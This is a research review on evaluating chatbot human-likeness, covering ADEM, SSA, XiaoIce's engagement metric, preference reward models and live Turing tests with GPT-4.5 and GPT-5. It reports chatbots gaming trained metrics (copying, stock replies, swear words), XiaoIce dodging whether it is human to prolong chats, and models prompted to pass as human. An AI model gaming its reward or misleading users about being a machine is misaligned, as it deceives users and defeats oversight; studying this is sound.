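*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the detector. The paper compares 4,146 conversations between people and a shopping assistant with 3,549 in which language models played the customer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could tell real customers from simulated ones only 57% of the time when simply asked to. A basic classifier that looked at words and word pairs was right 92% of the time, and Gemini reached 99% after training on examples. The first result alone might have suggested that the simulated customers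 were nearly human.

A discriminator can be just as misleading when it is trained on different simulators from the one it scores. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021) warned in *On the Use of Linguistic Features* that trained evaluators may overfit to the methods that produced their bad examples. This happened when Meshi's team trained a discriminator only on simulators that worked from written instructions. It gave conversations from a simulator trained on real customers an average 96% probability of being human. A discriminator trained on that simulator gave its conversations a probability of practically zero.

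A low detection rate therefore shows only that one detector, with a given amount of training and text, didn't find a difference. It is stronger evidence that the system is human-like if the detector was trained on that system, saw long conversations and has passed tests like Li's. It is stronger still if several kinds of detector fail, because one kind can miss differences that another detects. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine language models write replies to social media posts. Two of the models that were harder for a classifier to detect were among those that differed most from people in the topics and emotions they expressed.

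Pagan's team also tried generating 20 replies and keeping the one that looked least like a machine's. The replies chosen this way were harder to detect but less similar in meaning to what the person had actually said. Even with the best adjustments, the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time.

High detection rates are easier to interpret, but they may not help to compare systems. Meshi's fully trained discriminator gave all three simulators an average score of 0.004, even though the two based on real conversations behaved more like customers than the third on other measures. But in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simpler classifier detected 24 simulators with accuracies from 90.9% to 99.6%, and the simulators that were easier to detect also tended to be further from real users on other measures. A weaker detector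 can therefore be more useful for ranking systems, provided that nobody takes its failure to detect a system as proof that the system is human-like.

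## ADEM: a model trained to predict human ratings

Researchers can train a model to predict the rating a person would give a reply, instead of training a classifier to judge whether a person wrote it. The best-known early attempt was ADEM, the "automatic dialogue evaluation model", which a group centred on McGill University in Montreal published in 2017. A year earlier, the group had found that the usual automatic scores for chatbots hardly agreed with human judgement.

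### Two good replies with no words in common

Those scores compared a chatbot's reply with a reference, the reply that a person had actually given. The most common one, BLEU, came from machine translation:

BLEU-N = b (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

P_n is the share of the reply's n-word strings that also appear in the reference, and b is a penalty for short replies. N is usually 4.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how scoring replies by word overlap fails. Someone asks a friend what to do tonight, and the friend suggests a movie. The recorded answer is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot answers, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both answers are reasonable, but they share no words, so the chatbot scores 0. Unlike good translations of a sentence, good replies to a message can mean opposite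 things.

To measure the problem, Liu's team had computer science volunteers rate, from 1 to 5, 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 replies to technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The ratings from two random halves of the volunteers had a correlation of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. BLEU-4's correlation with the ratings was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.12 on Ubuntu, and the Ubuntu correlation could easily be chance. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one in a billion, because if no phrases of one length match, the whole product is zero, or nearly zero in versions that add a small constant.

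Even the 0.34 correlation was too high. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the Twitter data in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, the paper that introduced ADEM, and found that every message began with a marker for the speaker, which BLEU had counted as a matching word. Without these markers, the correlation fell to 0.14 and was no longer significant.

Liu and colleagues suggested learning a score from data, using either a discriminator or a model of human ratings. They also said that learning to judge conversation might be no easier than learning to converse, in which case researchers would still need human judges.

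### How ADEM scores a reply

ADEM learned from crowdworkers' ratings of 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations. The replies came from four sources:

- a program that looked up an existing reply by matching words
- a neural network that also chose among existing replies
- a neural network that wrote its own
- other crowdworkers, who wrote new replies for the study

Each reply received one rating from 1 to 5.

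To score a reply, ADEM first converts the conversation, the reference and the reply into lists of 50 numbers, which can be written c, h and y. The network that does this had already learned to continue Twitter conversations, and the ratings didn't change it. The score is

score = (c · My + h · Ny − α) / β

The dot stands for multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results, which gives a high number when the lists are similar. M and N are tables of weights that transform the reply's list before the comparison, and α and β are constants chosen so that scores start between 1 and 5. Training adjusts only M and N, to reduce the squared difference between the score and the human rating. The two tables contain 5,000 weights, which the team fitted on 2,872 rated replies, keeping the rest for tuning and testing.

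The table shows the correlations with human ratings on the 616 test replies, first for individual replies and then for the average scores of the four sources.

| Score | Single replies | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.07 | −0.54 |
| ROUGE, a score from text summarisation | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| ADEM | 0.44 | 0.95 |

ADEM predicted the ratings clearly better than counting words did, but a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about 19% of the variation in them. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict, since each rating came from one person. The correlation of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks because it was calculated from four points.

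In a harder test, Lowe and colleagues left each source out of ADEM's training in turn, then had ADEM score that source's replies. The correlation with human ratings averaged 0.13, and was 0.03 for the network that chose among existing replies. They concluded that ADEM could generalise to every source except that network. This is the paper's most relevant test for a reward, because every update turns the chatbot into a system that the scorer was not trained on.

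### Appropriate is not the same as human

Raters scored the overall quality of each reply and never had to say whether a person or a machine had written it, although the paper's title mentions the Turing test. Lowe and colleagues made the "simplifying assumption" that a chatbot is good if people rate its replies as appropriate. This was defensible in 2017, when chatbots often gave inappropriate replies. Crowdworkers also disagreed much more about other qualities, such as how informative a reply was.

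The ratings contain little information about how machines write, because three of the four sources of replies supplied sentences that people had written. Two of these sources were programs that looked up replies. They did badly because their sentences didn't fit the conversation, so low ratings often went to human-written sentences.

People also rate generic replies highly, since such replies suit many conversations. Lowe and colleagues warned that a model trained on these ratings would also score generic replies highly, so using ADEM as a reward could bring back the dull replies that Li's team had tried to eliminate. They suggested combining ADEM with a discriminator, which would easily detect a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer.

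### "fantastic! how are you?"

*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested the trained model on Twitter conversations whose real replies had an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5. ADEM scored each real reply and various replacements for it, using the real reply as the reference each time.

| Reply | Average ADEM score |
|---|---|
| The real reply | 2.75 |
| The real reply with its words reversed | 2.75 |
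| The real reply with its words jumbled | 2.73 |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 2.65 |
| The conversation so far, repeated | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |

ADEM scored "fantastic! how are you?" higher than the real reply in 87% of conversations. Removing the punctuation raised the score 64% of the time, though human raters hardly noticed the difference.

ADEM's scores are bunched together. Lowe and colleagues had already noted that squared error encourages predictions near the average. Scores in a narrow range can still work as a reward if they rank replies correctly, because REINFORCE subtracts a baseline. ADEM's ranking was the bigger problem, since it scored a stock phrase above the real reply and did not distinguish a sentence from its reverse.

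Sai and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to the formula. For a given conversation and reference, it simplifies to

score = a · y − b

where a is a fixed list of numbers and b is a constant. If two very different replies both score 4.5, then any reply whose list lies halfway between theirs must also score 4.5, even if it is nonsense. The researchers thought a non-linear formula might do better.

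They also used the formula to attack ADEM. They used its weights to calculate a list of numbers that would score between 4.6 and 4.9, then searched 470,000 tweets for ones with similar lists. The best tweets found this way scored 3.62 on average, and an exhaustive search raised that to 3.93. But when annotators rated ADEM's top choices for 250 conversations, the average was 1.9. In one conversation, someone mentioned getting over a cold, and the person who actually replied hoped it would clear up soon. ADEM gave that reply 2.9, but gave 3.9 to an offer of an autographed copy of something.

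### The first author's own account

Ryan Lowe, the paper's first author, later published a critique of it on ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers reflect on their own past papers. The site, which was Lowe's idea, opened in 2019. An accompanying NeurIPS workshop, *Retrospectives*, asked authors what a paper had left out that readers should now know about it.

The most important omission from the ADEM paper was an experiment in which the team tested ADEM on the ratings from the 2016 study and found no correlation with human judgement. They had expected this for the Ubuntu conversations but not for the Twitter ones, because ADEM had been trained on Twitter conversations. They attributed the result to differences in how the two studies had collected data and chosen raters. Lowe now thinks it should have been a "red flag" and that the paper should have reported it.

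Lowe also disclosed that the team had cherry-picked the sample conversations in the main text. They chose two in which ADEM's scores made sense and one in which they didn't, without telling readers that the selection wasn't random. They also looked for examples with scores outside the range of 2 to 3, where most scores fell.

A student had tested ADEM on 84 hand-written replies and sent the team the results. Short replies averaged 3.5 whether or not they were relevant, while real replies averaged 3.1 and "trash" replies 2.9. Lowe attributed the higher scores for short replies to the crowdworkers who wrote the human examples. They were paid little and had no incentive to write longer answers, so they wrote the shortest replies that would pass. The team had tried to correct for length during training, but Lowe doubts that this fully worked.

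The paper had won an award at a leading conference, and many researchers cited it, but Lowe knew of nobody who had used ADEM to evaluate a chatbot. By 2019 the field had become more skeptical. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) acknowledged that trained metrics matched human ratings more closely than word overlap did, but cited the attacks on ADEM and called reliable trained metrics an open problem.

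The field did correct itself, but this depended heavily on what ADEM's creators chose to share. They had released the trained model, so Sai's team could attack it. They couldn't release the ratings because the university's ethics board refused permission, as they had forgotten to tell the crowdworkers that the data would become public. Outsiders could not have known about the failed experiment until Lowe described it.

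Some of the warnings were already in the 2017 paper. Its main text reported weak results on unseen sources, and its appendix included randomly chosen failures. In one, the reply to a conversation about college relationships was "king james". A person rated it 1, and ADEM rated it 5 after rescaling.

Lowe still considered the approach promising. Lowe thought a model trained on many more rated replies, with several human references for each conversation, could learn to compare a reply with the range of things people might say. Such a model would come closer than ADEM to measuring human-likeness, but collecting several references for every conversation is difficult.

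### Chatbots trained to please a metric

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to find attacks, rather than designing them as Sai's team had. They trained Blenderbot, a chatbot from Facebook, with a metric's score as the reward. They tested six newer metrics on three collections of conversations, repeating each experiment ten times and keeping the run with the highest score. Unlike ADEM, these metrics don't need a reference, so they can score any reply to any message.

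Blenderbot almost always ended up copying parts of the conversation, giving the same reply to everything, or inserting words from the conversation into a fixed template. The table shows the results on the Persona-Chat conversations. Each metric has its own scale, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Human replies | Copying the conversation | Strategy found by training |
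|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval model | 0.61 | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.977 |
| USR, masked language model | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.794 | 0.852 |
| USR, combined | 0.59 | 7.51 | 8.93 | 7.54 |
| Gao's discriminator | −0.10 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.813 |
| MAUDE | 0.36 | 0.951 | 0.898 | 0.933 |
| Blender language model | 0.27 | 0.153 | 0.223 | 0.250 |

The strategy found by training scored higher than human replies on five of the six metrics. With the second metric, Blenderbot told everyone it was a stay-at-home mother trying to work out what to do with its life. Metrics that correlated well with human ratings could still be exploited. The combined USR score had one of the two highest correlations, yet plain copying scored well above human replies on it.

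These findings are compatible. Deriu and colleagues calculated the correlations on replies from people and ordinary chatbots, none of which answered every message with the same sentence. A metric can rank ordinary replies well and still overrate a few strange ones. Those few have little effect on a correlation, but training a program to raise the score will push it toward them.

The fourth metric is the discriminator that Gao's team had hardened through dozens of rounds of attack. It was the only one that copying didn't fool, but Blenderbot, a new attacker, raised its score from almost zero to 0.813 with a string of swear words, asterisks and exclamation marks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gao's method, because the discriminator was trained on Reddit and gave even human replies in Persona-Chat a score close to zero.

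These were deliberate searches for the worst case. The training procedure Deriu and colleagues describe also includes nothing like the maximum-likelihood training that kept Li's adversarial system stable. Including human replies might have slowed the collapse, but the researchers knew of no way to fix the weakness in the metrics themselves.

### One tool, two communities

When a metric is used to train a system rather than just evaluate it, it becomes what developers of large language models call a reward model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that metrics and reward models are essentially the same tool, studied by two communities. Both are meant to score generated text as a human would, and both can give high scores for length, confidence or style rather than quality.

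The two communities rarely cite each other. Gehrmann analysed the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% were to work in the other field. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models.

Two small experiments suggest what researchers lose through this separation. On the hard part of a reward-model benchmark for translation, Gehrmann tested a three-year-old translation metric that was tiny by current standards. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although it did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. On a benchmark for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source, a metric trained for the task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, and no prompted language model exceeded 0.50. Neither experiment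 involved conversation, but both show that a specialised metric can beat a much larger general model.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU to score pairs of chatbot answers against five references written by strong language models. In 74.2% of pairs, the higher-scoring answer was the one users preferred, only slightly below the rate for a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched users' preferences in 65.1% of pairs. The paper then used BLEU as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when a smaller reward model supplied the reward.

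This is compatible with what Liu's team found. Requests to an assistant often call for particular facts or a particular format, so good answers overlap more than casual replies do. Liu's team had expected BLEU to work better on more constrained tasks. The references also came from language models, so the reward encouraged answers like a good assistant's rather than a person's.

Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods, test data and warnings but stay separate, because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Someone who tracked Blenderbot's training using only the metric that supplied the reward would have seen the score rise in all six Persona-Chat experiments, including the one that ended with the model producing swear words.

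## Rating replies, counting turns and asking for preferences

Developers can also collect people's reactions directly instead of building a model like ADEM to predict their ratings. They have asked people to rate single replies, measured how long people keep talking to a chatbot, and asked people which of two speakers or answers they prefer. These methods don't require anyone to guess whether the partner is human, so the data is easier to collect, but it is unclear how well they measure human-likeness.

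### Meena's sensible and specific replies

Google's chatbot Meena was a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters that learned by maximum likelihood from 40 billion words of public social media conversations. To evaluate it, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, had crowdworkers answer two yes-or-no questions about each reply. The first was whether the reply made sense in context, which ruled out anything confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If it did, the second was whether it was specific to that context. A reply that made no sense automatically counted as not specific. The sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA, is

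SSA = ½ (share of sensible replies + share of specific replies)

In the paper's example, someone says "I love tennis." The reply "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both sensible and specific. Suppose a chatbot gives four replies, two like the one about Federer, one "That's nice" and one piece of nonsense. Three of the four are sensible and two are specific, so its SSA is (75% + 50%)/2, or 62.5%.

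The second question is meant to catch the "I don't know" problem. The team built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT. But none of its replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

The next table shows the scores from free conversations of at least 14 turns. Mitsuku is the earlier name of Worswick's Kuki, though the team tested a different version from the one that competed for the Loebner Prize.

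| Who replied | SSA |
|---|---|
| People talking to people | 86% |
| Meena, full version | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 31% |

Across versions of Meena, SSA rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell, with perplexity accounting for 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93). Perplexity is a rescaling of the average log-probability a model assigns to human text, so the result suggested that plain likelihood training, on a large enough scale, was already making chatbots more sensible and specific. But the versions in this comparison all learned from the same data and chose their replies in the same way. The full version of Meena scored seven points higher than the basic one without predicting human text any better. The gain came from limiting each word to the 40 most probable choices and from a rule that removed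 replies repeating an earlier turn.

### What a reply can lack and still get full marks

Adiwardana and colleagues also asked crowdworkers directly whether replies looked like something a person might say. Their answers correlated closely with SSA across the chatbots tested (R² = 0.96). The team still preferred SSA, partly because it penalises dull replies. But people often give dull replies, and only 75% of the human replies in free conversation were specific. The researchers attributed this to a momentary lack of ideas, interest or knowledge. A program trained to maximise SSA would never say "That's nice". As with asking questions, it could exceed the human rate, scoring 100% where people score 86%.

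A reply can also earn full marks without sounding like a person. The invented reply "Tennis is a wonderful sport that combines physical fitness with mental strategy!" makes sense and is about tennis, but few people would say it to a friend. Adiwardana's team acknowledged that SSA leaves out empathy and humour. They told crowdworkers in advance that the conversation was with a chatbot, to discourage judges and developers from focusing on deception. This probably made the ratings more consistent, but it also meant nobody was looking for signs of a machine.

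SSA can't detect a lack of variety either, because crowdworkers judge each reply separately. A chatbot could mention Federer to every tennis fan without lowering its score. Meena generated 20 candidate replies and gave the most probable one, which raised SSA by about ten points over generating a single reply. This may also have made its replies less varied, as lowering the temperature did for Hashimoto and colleagues' model.

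### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion for long-term emotional relationships, and by 2018 it had 660 million users. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) evaluated it by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns that a user and the chatbot exchange in one sitting. Their goal was long-term engagement, and they considered the Turing test "not sufficient" for measuring it.

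Their paper describes chatting as a reinforcement learning problem in which the chatbot chooses a reply, or one of its 230 skills, to maximise expected CPS. In practice the developers did much of the optimisation themselves, by releasing new features and watching what users did. CPS rose from 5 for the first version to 23 for the fourth, and stayed there. Conversations between people averaged 9 in the team's user study.

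The obvious way to game this measure is to prolong conversations with empty replies. Zhou's team gave the example of "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which can add another turn. They averaged CPS over one to six months because people who keep getting such replies stop coming back. This is a reasonable way to penalise a chatbot that bores people, but it doesn't penalise one that people find too hard to leave.

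Holding attention differs from resembling a person because people get tired, run out of things to say and have other things to do. A perfect mimic of the people in Microsoft's study would score 9, so a score of 23 is evidence that a system differs from them. The two aims can also conflict. In one sample conversation, a user asks XiaoIce whether it is human, and it replies that he'll know after chatting with it more. This gives him a reason to keep talking, even though, according to the paper's ethics section, users should never be confused about whether they are talking to a machine.

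Zhou and colleagues described XiaoIce's personality as "superhuman" and impossible to find in a real person, and worried that users might become addicted. The longest conversation in their logs lasted more than 29 hours and had 7,151 turns. They limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health, which also restricted the long conversations that CPS rewards.

XiaoIce's result in Meena's evaluation supports the same conclusion. XiaoIce kept people talking two and a half times as long as other people did, but its SSA of 31% was the lowest of any system in the table. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the testers used a limited version of XiaoIce and mostly shared one account, which interfered with its memory of each user. They also noticed empathy and personality in its replies, which SSA doesn't measure.

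### Asking which speaker sounds more human

Ratings are hard to compare across people because one person's 3 may be another's 4. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Margaret Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) replaced them with comparisons. A crowdworker reads two complete conversations side by side and chooses between one speaker from each. Reading whole conversations also lets crowdworkers notice faults, such as repetition, that they can't see in a single reply.

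The researchers tested 13 wordings of the question on a pair of conversations, one with a person and one with a weak chatbot, collecting about 20 answers for each wording. "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" produced 87.5% agreement. "Which speaker sounds more human?" produced 76.9%, and asking people to guess which speaker was a bot produced 71.4%. At that sample size, the last two figures differ by about one vote. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced Blenderbot, used ACUTE-Eval as its main evaluation and kept the long-conversation question word for word.

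Crowdworkers judged people to sound more human than four chatbots in 54% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the chatbot. The 54% was for a chatbot that chose its replies from existing sentences instead of composing them. That is close to the 50% expected by chance, but the crowdworkers only read transcripts and couldn't question the speakers.

Asking people which chatbot they would rather talk to produced almost the same ranking as asking which seemed more human. In 2019, many chatbots repeated themselves or lost track of the conversation, which made them both less pleasant and less human, so the choice of question made little difference. It matters more for systems that no longer make these mistakes.

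### Preferences become the reward

From 2022, with OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, pairwise comparison moved from evaluation to training. People compare answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

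Asking for preferences resembles Turing's game in that a judge chooses between two candidates, but the judge now picks the better answer instead of trying to identify the human. A human-written answer is treated like any other candidate and can lose. A win rate above 50% is also desirable, since an assistant that people always preferred to a human expert would be a success.

This training probably makes models less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predicted 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that had been post-trained, or trained further to act as assistants. The base model predicted responses better in almost every comparison, though the average differences were small,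 at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But in Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even as the base models improved.

These experiments measured choices, such as whether a string of letters is a word, and didn't isolate preference training from the rest of post-training. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar shift in writing. It compares how a person, a base model and its post-trained version continue the same human-written opening at about the same length. The post-trained version's text is less like human text than the base model's.

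Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Binz's team also tested Centaur, a model further trained on human responses from earlier experiments. It predicted people's responses better than its base model did, even on tasks it wasn't trained on.

### Do people prefer human-like text?

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human the tone of a text is by using GPT-2 to estimate who would be likely to say it:

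HumT = log [ P(he or she said "text") / P(it said "text") ]

On this measure of human-like tone, "Hello!" scores above zero and a piece of computer code scores below zero. The researchers applied it to five collections of answers that people had compared, with hundreds of thousands of examples. In each collection, the preferred answers sounded less human on average than the rejected ones. The largest gap was 4%, in PRISM, which had 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Greetings were an exception, with the preferred replies 3% more human in tone.

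These averages can't show that tone caused the preference, because the answers in a pair often came from different models, and a stronger model may write better answers that also have fewer pleasantries. The team tested the effect of tone more directly by training a version of Meta's Llama 3 on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the answer with the less human tone. Crowdworkers then compared this version with the original on prompts where the new version's tone was noticeably less human. They preferred the new version 40% of the time and the original 36%, which was not a significant difference.

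HumT also measures something narrower than human-likeness. "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe" scores as extremely human in tone, but a person asked for the capital of Malawi would be more likely to say just "Lilongwe". Some crowdworkers complained about wordiness and about a program saying it was sorry when it couldn't feel anything. They may have been objecting to the habits of chatbots more than to those of people. Still, human-written answers scored higher on HumT than language models' answers to the same prompts, so it does measure something that people do.

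In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked about human-likeness and preference separately. They paired real answers from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora with AI answers to the same questions. For each pair, 100 people chose which answer seemed more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse.

| AI answers | Chosen as more human-written | Preferred |
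|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| Written with a real answer as an example | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Rewritten to remove excessive explanation | 31.1% | 67.4% |

For the answers written directly, the figures imply that in at least 54% of comparisons people preferred the AI answer but judged the real one more human. Rewards for human-likeness and for preference would therefore have favored opposite answers in more than half the pairs. The two questions appeared on the same screen, so answering one may have influenced the other, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

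However, the rewritten answers in the table did best on both questions, so the table doesn't show that people dislike human-like writing. The gains in preference were small enough to be due to chance. Together, the two studies are good evidence that preference and human-likeness are different targets, but weak evidence that raising either one lowers the other.

### The case against human-like assistants

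Even if users did prefer a human manner, it might be bad for them. Cheng and colleagues review research linking human-like systems to excessive trust, emotional dependence and the disclosure of private information. They also found that texts with a more human tone tended to suggest a closer relationship (a correlation of 0.87) and a speaker of lower status (−0.80 with status). GPT-2 produced these scores, so the correlations partly reflect its associations. Regardless of those correlations, a human manner can also be dishonest. An assistant that says it can imagine the feeling of sun on its skin sounds more human but is misleading.

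*CompanionSim* (2026) offers some support from 2,240 simulated conversations. People who read the transcripts liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots behaved like companions. But these readers were judging someone else's conversations, and XiaoIce's users evidently felt differently about their own.

The effects also vary by country. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of a chatbot they knew was an AI. The most human-like version had a name, wrote informally, varied its response speed and showed empathy. On average, people rated it 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale than the least human-like version. A design that increased trust or engagement in one country could reduce it in another. The researchers concluded that the risk comes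 from the combination of design and culture, and argued against uniform restrictions.

### The case for human-like simulations

When a program stands in for a person, however, it needs to be human-like. Turing's respondent, with its slow and faulty arithmetic, could be a good simulated pupil. Binz and colleagues suggest using such models to design lessons, train psychiatrists on difficult cases, and predict how people will respond to a policy. A simulated patient that was always clear and cooperative would be poor practice for a psychiatrist, even if people enjoyed talking to it.

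Researchers can also use simulated users to train assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user each copy talked to. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a human. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages to chatbots. Language models scored every copy's answers by the same criteria.

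The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants. The copy trained with the role-playing user won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, so the training had made almost no difference. The copy trained with the more realistic user won 58% against the original and 57% against the other copy. The researchers argue that role-playing models are too predictable and cooperative to prepare an assistant for real users, who rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

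Telling the role-playing model to be impatient, or giving it some other personality, helped but didn't close the gap on a benchmark of real requests. Using a larger model didn't improve the role-playing user, though it did make the simulated user trained on real messages more useful. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) also found that models trained to write the user's side of a conversation matched real users better than assistants told to play users. *HumanLM* (2026) trained a simulator to work out a user's beliefs and emotions before replying. In a study with 111 participants, the simulator scored highest for human-likeness and similarity to real responses.

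In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user had to resemble people, while the assistant had to serve them. Realism helped most when a good answer depended on what the user wanted. On the benchmark's creative writing tasks, the assistant trained with the realistic user met 12.9 percentage points more of the criteria than the one trained with the basic role-playing user. In mathematics and coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong whoever is asking, the two assistants did not differ significantly.

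## Live Turing tests with current language models

Several language models have passed a short Turing test against real people, but they did so reliably only when their instructions described a suitable character to play. In a live test, the judges choose their own questions and try to identify the machine, whereas the ACUTE-Eval crowdworkers only read finished conversations.

### One hidden partner or two

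The simplest live test gives the judge one hidden partner to label as human or machine. An online game ran this test in 2023, and IFLScience's *Human Or Not* reports that 1.5 million people made more than 10 million guesses in the first month. Players correctly labelled human partners 73% of the time and chatbots 60% of the time, which would be an accuracy of 66.5% with equal numbers of each. Many players took typos and slang as signs of a person, but some of the chatbots produced both. Rude language was a better clue and correctly identified a player as human 86.7% of the time, presumably because companies train their models to avoid it.

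A judge who questions only one partner per test can lean towards the same answer every time. Turing described a version of this format in 1952, according to the OECS encyclopedia entry *The Turing Test*, in which members of a jury question one hidden player at a time. He worried that they would keep answering "machine" to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled.

In a three-party Turing test, the judge talks with both a person and a machine, can compare them, and must decide which one is human. This probably makes the test harder for the machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, note that judges in earlier three-party tests correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

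### Five minutes with two strangers

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate comes from Jones and Bergen's study. They ran it first with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the machine's human rival. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes to question both the human and the machine. Messages could have at most 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that instant answers wouldn't reveal which partner was the machine. The analysis covered 1,023 games, which typically had about eight messages and lasted just over four minutes.

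Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and they gave it the rules, recent news and some facts that the human players would know. The persona prompt added a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that they gave the basic prompt.

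The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups. LLaMa's overall win rate of 56% combines two rather different results. It won 45% of its games with undergraduates, which was not significantly below 50%, but with only 108 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. The undergraduates may have been fairly good at spotting LLaMa, so its pass in that group is weak evidence.

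ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, served as a check that the judges weren't simply guessing. They usually recognized it as a machine. When they mistook it for a human, it was often because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One judge thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. By 2025, people knew ChatGPT's style well enough that ELIZA could pass as human to some judges because it wrote differently.

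UC San Diego's announcement, *AI can seem more human than real humans*, calls the study the first empirical evidence that a modern AI system can pass the Turing test. According to OECS, however, no reported test has met all of Turing's specifications. Jones and Bergen reply to this kind of objection that Turing left much unspecified, including whether the judges should be experts. For using the verdict as a reward, what the judges were responding to matters more than whether the test was the one Turing described.

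### Fifteen minutes and GPT-5

To see whether more time would help judges, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each with 205 Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's result was only just significantly above 50%, and LLaMa's was not significantly above it.

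The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers, win rates in the five-minute games had been 65% for LLaMa and 27% for ELIZA, and both fell by about ten points in the longer games. Either fall could be due to chance, but both are in the direction that defenders of longer tests would expect. Even with nearly three times as many messages, the judges didn't do better than chance against either language model. Jones and Bergen suggest trying an hour or more, which would be closer to the five-hour test that Christian thought people would win easily.

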